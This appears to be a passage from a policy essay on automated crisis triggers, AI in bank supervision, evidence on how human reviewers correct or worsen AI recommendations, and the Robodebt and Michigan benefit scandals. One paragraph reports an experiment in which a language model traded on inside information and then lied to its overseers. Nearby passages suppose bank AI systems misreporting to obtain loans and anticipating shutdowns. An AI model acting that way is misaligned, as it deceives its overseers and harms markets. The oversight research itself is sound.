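| US stock market circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A 15-minute halt at 7% and 13%, closure for the day at 20% | Almost none |
| US prompt corrective action | A bank's capital falls into a lower category | Increasingly severe measures, possibly closure | Some, mainly over the choice of measure |
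| Basel guide for the countercyclical capital buffer | Lending grows much faster than the economy | A suggested capital requirement of up to 2.5% | Wide, with an explanation |

Circuit breakers give traders time to think and to find buyers. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the market triggered a trading halt on four days. A working group of exchanges and market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

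China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it hit both again within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Investors who feared that the market would close had a reason to sell while they still could, which pushed prices further towards the threshold, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. Share prices were falling for other reasons too, so two days of trading can't show how much of the drop the rule caused. But the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and investors had little time after the first halt to do anything except sell.

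Breeden raises the possibility of similar guardrails for AI trading, including kill switches that would limit or stop it across a market. Daníelsson doubts that authorities can simply turn AI off. Firms may depend on it for other operations, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents, and the systems may anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it. These problems are smaller for a 15-minute pause in share trading, because the rest of a firm keeps working.

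Prompt corrective action is a US law that sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires regulators to act more severely as a bank drops through them. In the lowest categories, regulators may dismiss directors or close the bank. The law is meant to stop officials from waiting too long, but it would not have prevented the delays at SVB. At the end of 2022 SVB's main capital ratio was 12%, against an average of 10% at comparable large banks, because the rules let it leave the losses on its bonds out of the calculation.

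The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sees this as a general weakness because capital tends to lag behind other signs of trouble, such as poor liquidity. In 2011 it recommended that regulators consider other triggers, but it reported after the failures that they had never added any. The Federal Reserve also proposed early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never completed them. A liquidity trigger would probably have flagged SVB. Under the rules that applied before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

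In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asks for measurable criteria for when examiners should take stronger action. Federal Reserve officials objected that specific criteria could leave examiners too little discretion when new risks appear. The objection is reasonable, since a standard rule might miss a bank with customers as unusual as SVB's. But SVB's examiners had that discretion and mostly waited. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised Signature, has since chosen a compromise. Examiners still decide whether to take stronger action, but if they decide against it when a serious concern is unresolved at the end of an examination cycle, they have to justify this in writing.

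The capital buffer allows officials even more freedom. Under the international Basel standards, national authorities can make banks build up extra capital during a credit boom and let them use it in a slump. The guide compares total private credit, as a percentage of annual economic output, with its long-run trend. It suggests no buffer if the gap is 2 points or less and 2.5% if it is 10 points or more, with a straight line in between. If credit stands at 156% of output and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points:

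suggested buffer = 2.5% × (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1.25%

A bank with 40 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another 0.5 billion in capital. Officials may set a different figure, but they have to explain their decision.

Researchers at the BIS found that the credit-to-GDP gap gives better early warning of banking crises than most other single indicators, but it is harder to use in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl calculated in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate without data from later years. The credit-to-GDP ratio also rises when output collapses, so a recession can raise the buffer guide just when banks should be using their buffers.

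Discretion gave the Bank of England a buffer to release when the pandemic began. The guide's suggested buffer had been zero in the preceding years, but the Bank set one of 1% anyway. In March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending. However, the buffer changes slowly, and banks usually get a year's notice of an increase, so this case is weak evidence about whether officials could sensibly depart from a trigger within an hour.

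### Would banks abuse a guaranteed loan?

A bank that knows it can always borrow may hold less cash and take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. Haircuts and a high interest rate reduce moral hazard, and Danielsson and Uthemann include collateral rules for this purpose. Leaving the decision to officials doesn't remove it either. Officials decided over a weekend to protect SVB's uninsured depositors, who got all their money back, and depositors elsewhere may now expect the same. A published facility at least lets the central bank set its terms in advance, when no bank is about to collapse.

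The terms of a lending programme can still be wrong. The Federal Reserve tied the interest rate on its March 2023 lending programme to market rates. By the end of that year, the rate had fallen to about half a percentage point below what the Fed paid banks on their deposits. A bank could borrow $1 billion, deposit it at the Fed and earn about $5 million a year from the difference. Officials closed the gap in January 2024. Banks had found it within months, and an AI system looking for such gaps would presumably find it sooner.

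Banks may also try to influence the trigger, in line with Goodhart's law. When SVB broke its own limit for interest-rate risk in April 2022, it changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. It also adopted milder assumptions for its liquidity stress tests. The Federal Reserve adds that if stricter rules had applied from a certain size, the bank might have stayed below it. A lending facility therefore needs triggers that no single bank controls, such as prices across a large market. Even these aren't safe if several AI systems learn that a brief wave of selling triggers central bank lending.

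A central bank could keep the threshold secret to prevent this. But then Northmoor's system could no longer predict when help would come, and the facility would lose much of its power to stop a run.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on the measure it triggers. An unnecessary trading halt delays trades by 15 minutes. An unnecessary offer of loans against good collateral does little harm if nobody borrows, although the announcement could itself alarm depositors. Closing a sound bank by mistake would be far worse and practically impossible to reverse. This suggests automating temporary measures and secured loans before anything that takes away a bank's licence or its owners' property, even if all are equally urgent.

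A common trigger also makes everybody react at once. This is dangerous with a trading halt, because those who wait lose the chance to sell. A lending facility should reduce the rush, since banks can still borrow later, but only if there is enough money for all of them. If the central bank offers 50 billion in total and banks expect to need 80 billion, each has a reason to borrow before the others, and the facility itself causes a run. A limit for each bank, based on the collateral it has lodged, would prevent this.

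### A trigger or an AI that chooses

Danielsson and Uthemann expect central banks to need a second kind of automation besides triggers. Each central bank would run its own AI engine, which several authorities would train together by sharing model weights but not the underlying data. The engine would monitor the financial system in real time and link directly to the banks' AI systems. In a crisis, it would query those systems for their reactions to various measures, simulate the results and carry out the best measure, either by itself or with a human on the loop.

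Officials exercise their discretion when they set a trigger, so a bank can read the terms and count on the loan. The engine, by contrast, chooses the measure itself during the crisis. Northmoor's system would have to forecast whether the engine will lend, to whom and on what terms, much as it has to forecast what a committee will do. The engine would be faster than the committee, but a bank that can't predict the engine's choice may still run.

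The engine would also rely on honest answers, but a bank that wants cheap loans gains if its system reports that it will sell everything unless help arrives. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The wrong-way risk would also be greatest in a systemic crisis, because the engine would be choosing measures where it has the least experience. A person on the loop could in theory stop a bad choice but is unlikely to do so within a few minutes, and the economists doubt that people can effectively oversee AI at machine speed.

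A simple trigger can't distinguish a genuine run from a computer fault that distorts prices for ten minutes, and it does nothing in a crisis that starts in a market nobody measures. The simulation engine might detect both the fault and the crisis. Central banks could get part of this benefit by running the simulations in quiet times, when officials can question the results and use them to choose thresholds and haircuts. In a crisis the trigger would release secured loans for the first day, up to each bank's limit. Officials would then have some hours to decide whether to extend the loans, change the terms or close a bank that can't repay.

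## Does human review improve an AI's recommendation?

Giving officials a few hours to review an automatic measure makes sense only if their review tends to improve it. That depends on how often the system is wrong and how well officials can tell when it is. Officials also make mistakes, and research on US bank supervision shows how much their judgements vary when no AI is involved.

### Two examiners, one bank

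US examiners sum up a bank's condition in a CAMELS rating from 1, the best, to 5. The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can block a merger. At many banks with a state charter, federal and state examiners take turns every 12 or 18 months. The rotation doesn't depend on the bank's health, so neither group should systematically get the weaker banks.

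*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The rules were identical, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management, the component that leaves the most room for judgement.

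State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and staff. States with especially lenient examiners also had more bank failures, which suggests that the leniency delayed necessary action.

Individual examiners also differ in how they rate banks. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations under 2,272 lead examiners. They estimate that, purely because of who leads the team, a bank whose condition merits a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of getting a 1. Banks respond to these ratings by holding more capital or lending less, so which examiner a bank happens to get affects its customers as well.

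An official's judgement is therefore a poor standard for counting an AI's mistakes. But the examiners' ratings, though inconsistent, still predicted later trouble better than a simple formula based on the banks' observable figures. *Noisy Experts?* does not compare the examiners with advanced machine learning, because progress would soon have made the result obsolete.

The examiners did less well at combining their six component ratings into an overall rating. A fixed weighting of the same six ratings predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings did. Using such a formula would reverse the usual division of labour, because people would supply the judgements and the formula would draw the conclusion.

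### When does a check add mistakes?

Imagine that an AI drafts 1,000 orders to banks and an official reviews every one. A share e of the drafts is wrong. She corrects a share c of the wrong drafts, but she also spoils a share f of the correct ones by changing something that was right. After her review, the share of wrong orders is:

final error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose she corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct drafts:

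| AI's error rate | Wrong drafts | Errors she corrects | Correct drafts she spoils | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 3.57% |

Her review helps when e is greater than f / (c + f), which here is 3 / 43, or about 7%. Below that, she does harm even though her skill hasn't changed, because there are fewer errors for her to catch and more correct drafts for her to spoil. If the AI were perfect, her review would make 3% of the orders wrong.

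In practice, the share of the AI's errors that an official catches (c) and the share of its good drafts that she spoils (f) would change as the AI improved. The obvious errors would probably disappear first, leaving the ones that are hard to spot. If she then caught only 20% of the errors, the AI would have to be wrong more than 13% of the time for her review to help. She might also learn to leave good drafts alone, which would lower f. An official who signs everything has a c and an f of zero, so her review has no effect.

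The formula gives every error equal weight. In the row for a 5% error rate, she corrects 20 orders and introduces errors into 28.5, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects do more than about 1.4 times as much harm, on average, as the ones she introduces. This could be the case if she reliably stops the AI's occasional orders to close a sound bank, and her own errors are a few needlessly strict reporting deadlines.

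For a yes-or-no decision, an official who reverses drafts at random has equal values of c and f, so she does harm unless the AI is wrong at least half the time.

In bail cases, an algorithm can estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and the judge may override its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These results depend on statistical inference, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. If the results are right, a court that knows only its judges' average performance could easily miss the few whose overrides improve on the algorithm.

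### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

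| Comparison | Effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

The table offers some evidence for both AI assistance (first row) and full automation (last row). An agency whose staff work without AI would probably gain by letting them use it. But once the AI is better at the task than the staff, their review tends to reduce accuracy.

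Two experiments with the same design used an AI with 73% accuracy, one to detect fake hotel reviews and the other to identify birds. People judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI managed alone. They identified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

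Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more reviewers are presumably now worse at the task than the AI they check, as the people who checked hotel reviews were.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with language models that allows a fairly direct estimate of c and f. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit with complicated rules, but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Experts had verified the correct answers.

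A control group of 31 participants worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

The caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. This would be a large improvement for clients, but the caseworkers would have scored at least 96% if they had accepted every suggestion. With chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, they scored 73%.

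For 35 questions, mostly hard ones, Gosciak and colleagues could compare the effects of correct and wrong suggestions:

| Questions | Correct answers without a chatbot | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the chatbot's errors and replaced 27.1% of its correct answers with wrong ones. By the formula, their review would improve on the chatbot's own answers only if the chatbot was wrong more than 59% of the time. Even on the easy questions, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than 33% of the time.

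After a wrong suggestion, the caseworkers did slightly worse than random guessing, which would have given 20% to 25% correct answers. On easy questions, most of them knew the answer until the chatbot contradicted it. They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

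These figures probably understate what a careful official could do. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, only 4% were very familiar with the material, and about 37% failed an attention check. An official at Northmoor's supervisor could open the file and spend an hour on it. But she might have forty files to review, and the inattention seen in the experiment may be realistic.

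### Analysts, adjudicators and online volunteers

Three financial analysts did better as reviewers in an experiment by researchers at the Federal Reserve Board. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) had the analysts answer questions about nine large European banks from the banks' public reports. The standard was a set of answers to the same questions that a research team had produced earlier, with several rounds of checking. The AI tool searched the reports and wrote an answer from the passages it found.

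| How the analysts worked | Agreement with the standard | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the reports themselves | 52.9% | 4.0 minutes |
| Accepting the AI's first answer | 58.9% | 0.3 minutes |
| Checking or following up when they saw fit | 65.9% | 1.2 minutes |

The analysts' judgement cut the rate of disagreement from 41% to 34%. This fits the formula, because an AI that is wrong this often leaves a reviewer plenty to correct. But three analysts are too few to settle much, and the tool used a 2024 model. The analyst who knew most about banking did better working alone than reviewing the AI's answers, agreeing with the standard 73% of the time alone, 67% when free to check the AI's answers and 60% when accepting them.

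*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, calls human review of general-purpose AI incoherent because a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out to find an error, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. The Federal Reserve experiment is a partial counterexample, since its analysts saved 70% of their time and still gave better answers, probably because confirming a figure in a bank's annual report is quicker than finding it. The argument is stronger for judging whether the bank's managers are competent, which offers no such shortcut.

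*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in Colorado of a language model that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Eight officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits worked on 200 old claims, with the model one week and without it the next. Members of the agency's quality team then compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

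All eight officials called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the quality team didn't prefer the drafts written with it. Two officials said the tool often gave them new ideas, and their drafts did improve. Without it, those two had written weaker drafts than their colleagues, so the tool may make officials' work more consistent even if it doesn't raise the average quality.

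The trial also shows that an agency could credit such a tool with improvements that have other causes if it compares AI-assisted work only with old files. The quality team preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But it also preferred the drafts that officials wrote in the trial without AI to those original questions, by 56% to 26%. These officials had no backlog and knew their work would be graded, and they may have been better than average to begin with.

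If human reviewers sometimes help and sometimes do harm, an agency might send them only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with more than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on tasks such as checking facts, reading long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the items. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9%, so sending them exactly those items would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The method they tested, which assigned items based on how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%.

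The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. This supports the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that systems often can't detect a case beyond their competence. Xu and colleagues also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. This raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy didn't improve significantly.

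### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers c because the official doesn't check enough to notice an error. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, raises f because the official rejects an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if it had beaten a human forecaster.

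*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military that traces automation bias to limited attention. People skip their own checks mainly when they are busy. Language models add to the problem because they explain their advice fluently and sound the same in every field, including those where the reader cannot check it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users treat fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan.

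A better AI can make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a higher-quality one, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel." If bank supervisors react the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

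Even attentive officials may follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation makes leniency less risky for judges, who can point to it if a decision turns out badly.

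Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve human review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges who face re-election become much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges relied on the algorithm more without using it any better.

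People may also follow advice selectively. In a Dutch experiment with 904 citizens, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't trust the algorithm more than the expert. The selective pattern was absent when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave at other times.

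The Los Angeles caseworkers accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many correct ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have raised both c and f, and telling them to trust the chatbot would have lowered both. Neither instruction helps much unless reviewers become better at recognising wrong suggestions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to people seeing the AI's answer before settling on their own. When a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person resolved disagreements, the results were better than with AI advice, except where people were barely better than chance.

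### What the official knows and the model doesn't

An override is most valuable when it rests on a relevant fact that the model lacked. Northmoor's supervisor had such a fact when the treasurer told her about the coming bond sale. But the treasurer had an interest in reassuring her, so she would need evidence of the sale before relying on it.

Bank examinations offer some evidence of how much such information matters. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts Federal Reserve ratings from earlier ratings, financial figures and market data. It explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings over 25,245 examinations from 2005 to 2023. The examiners' departures from its predictions show where human judgement adds to the figures or changes what they would imply. These departures weren't strictly overrides, because the examiners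 hadn't seen the predictions.

Examiners departed further from the model's prediction when they could learn more about the bank. Ratings based on a visit were 0.027 grades further from the prediction than ratings done off-site, a difference equal to about 12% of the average departure. Ratings by examiners based at least 50 miles away were 0.033 grades closer to the prediction. Visits mattered mostly at privately held banks. Listed banks have a share price and analysts who follow them, so examiners have less to discover by visiting.

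These differences are small, and examiners also depart from the model for reasons other than private information. Some are persistently tougher than others at every bank they rate. On average, examiners were most lenient during the global financial crisis and toughest in 2014, after new legislation. Departures that come from habit or the mood of the time probably add noise. Beyhaghi and colleagues find that banks with unexpectedly lenient ratings later had more bad loans, so some of the leniency was probably a mistake.

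Allowing only overrides that cite a specific fact would exclude some good ones. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners rated it 2 on five components and 3 on management. *Noisy Experts?* points out that they weighted management heavily enough to make the overall rating an unsatisfactory 3, which was a correct warning. On average, examiners put about half the total weight on management. Their opinion of a bank's managers is the hardest part of the rating to verify, and it may be the part they know most about and also get wrong most often.

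Some officials do catch a system's errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had caused a tool to show wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, presumably because they had details of the case that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. Angelova and colleagues report that the successful 10% of judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events.

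### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules may backfire. Many laws and policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. If people can't provide the protection legislators expect, this condition makes a flawed system look acceptable, so politicians and the public scrutinise it less and its flaws go unfixed.

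Suppose officials working alone make mistakes in 10% of benefit decisions. The agency buys an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, and a reviewer reduces this to 14.4%. Her review helps, but the public is still worse off than when officials decided alone, and parliament might never have allowed the system without a reviewer. Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can provide the oversight the agencies promise. He also worries that reviewers will be blamed for errors they couldn't have caught.

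*Humanwashing* (2026) similarly calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" so vague that it is practically meaningless. The phrase doesn't specify how many files the person sees, whether she can look beyond the draft or how often she changes it.

Most of the evidence since 2021 supports Green's premise that reviewers miss many errors, but the examples of the call workers and the Federal Reserve analysts show that review can help. His argument is strongest against review requirements that nobody has tested.

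Defenders of review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Banks and claimants may want to explain themselves to someone who can change the decision. An official who handles real cases can notice that ten errors share a cause and have the system stopped. The formula leaves this out because it treats every case separately. The official also keeps the skills that the authority would need if the system failed. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by someone who works for a software company, argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes. It adds that banks should still be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

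These purposes can justify human review that adds little accuracy, but only if the reviewer serves them. An official who signs forty orders in a morning doesn't hear from each bank, and she is unlikely to see what the cases have in common. Some of the benefits don't require her to approve every case. A claimant could speak to an official on appeal, and an auditor could look for common causes in a sample of cases.

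### From courts and laboratories to bank supervision

None of these experiments measured how often bank supervisors correct or worsen an AI's recommendations. The examiner studies compare examiners with models they never saw, and the experiments in which people saw an AI's advice involved judges, caseworkers, analysts or volunteers. So the rates of 18.5% and 27.1% from Los Angeles can't be used to predict the rates at a central bank.

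Unlike the people in these studies, supervisors can take weeks over a case, question the bank and consult colleagues. A caseworker in the experiment spent about 37 seconds on a question. The extra time and information should help supervisors catch more errors, but gathering it can also slow them down, as when they spent seven months working on an enforcement agreement for Silicon Valley Bank.

On the other hand, supervisors get less feedback. A bail judge can learn within months whether a released defendant returned to court. If a supervisor overrides a model and orders Northmoor to raise its ratio, and the bank survives, she can't tell whether the order saved it or was unnecessary. She may keep overriding correct recommendations for years without finding out. An authority would have the same difficulty measuring her c and f from its own records.

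Whether human review helps also depends on the type of advice. Risk scores and multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important paragraph. A supervisor who checks each sentence against the source won't notice the omission unless she reads the whole document. In a survey of 35 authorities, Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three quarters used AI in supervision, up from about a quarter a year earlier, and that summarising was the most common use.

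Screening tools avoid part of this problem. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a procedure that compares capital rules with the prospectuses of certain bonds meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble, and ranks the apparent divergences. In tests on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and the Indian lender Yes Bank, it found differences that later mattered in disputes over who should bear the losses. A supervisor can check each divergence against the two texts, so she should be able to dismiss most false ones. But if the model ranks a real one near the bottom, she may never get to it.

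## What happened when governments automated benefit decisions?

Benefits agencies have automated decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, some of them for years, and courts and public inquiries have since established in detail what went wrong. In the worst cases, people with very little money received demands for debts they didn't owe. Officials handled many of the harmful cases themselves, so the record only partly supports the view that an official should have approved every decision.

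### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less they receive. Employers reported annual wages to the tax office. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of figures and picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. An officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for details.

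From 2015 the department replaced most of this work with a scheme later known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel testimony, reconstructed how it worked, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. When software found a discrepancy, it sent the recipient a letter asking her to explain it online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then recalculated her benefit and demanded the difference, in many cases with a 10% penalty. The scheme used business rules rather than AI, and the commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

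Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia, an invented recipient, is out of work and claims the benefit for the first half of the tax year. She then finds a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights with work |
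|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | Not relevant, as she claimed nothing |
| False debt | $450 | $0 |

Mia received exactly what she was entitled to, but the software calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. It would also have been right if her employer had stated that she worked only in the second half of the year, because the software would then have spread the $26,000 over those 13 fortnights. The method therefore failed mainly for people with irregular work, who are also most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common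 sense* adds students to this group, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Mia could have cleared herself with payslips, but the department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected that many would not respond. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version.

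### Why it took four years to stop

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

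People outside the two departments noticed the error fairly quickly. By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals cancelled some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that he was satisfied the scheme raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers cited his report against all critics. The government didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser had told it that averages alone couldn't establish a debt.

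Most of the harm came from the delay. The Australian Government, in its response to the commission, counts 220,439 reviews under the online version before 2017 and 928,751 under the two versions that followed, so about four in five came after the press had described the fault.

The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but the government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. A class action settlement added about $112 million in 2022. The claimants appealed that settlement after the Royal Commission reported, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved an additional $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over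 $2.4 billion.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. According to the commission's own account of 2015, however, the department ran a manual version before the online system opened. Staff handled those cases but still relied on the employer's figure when nobody replied, so staff who followed their instructions would have sent Mia the same demand.

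### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to check unemployment benefits. Whereas Robodebt treated people only as debtors, MiDAS decided by itself whether they had committed fraud. It compared their claims with employers' records, and in some cases it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as the Australian software did with a year's. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system classified them as having lied on purpose. The state then reclaimed the benefit and added a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone who had properly received $3,000 could owe $15,000.

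No official checked these findings until August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review later found 93% of those it examined were wrong. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people. Government Technology reports that about 28,000 further findings had involved some human work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5% of those further findings it had reviewed that year.

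This is the closest any of the scandals comes to a comparison of decisions made with and without a person. The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but the comparison isn't clean because officials may have received different kinds of cases. Human review still performed poorly, since nearly half of the agency's fraud accusations were wrong even when a person was involved.

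Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings people contested. Appeals should have exposed the problem early, but the state auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't notified people properly, so many missed the deadline to appeal. Some learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

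In 2017 Michigan agreed to sweeping reforms, Bridge Michigan reports. It also began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages because it had taken their money without a fair procedure. The state settled for $20 million that autumn.

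### Dutch officials who decided the cases

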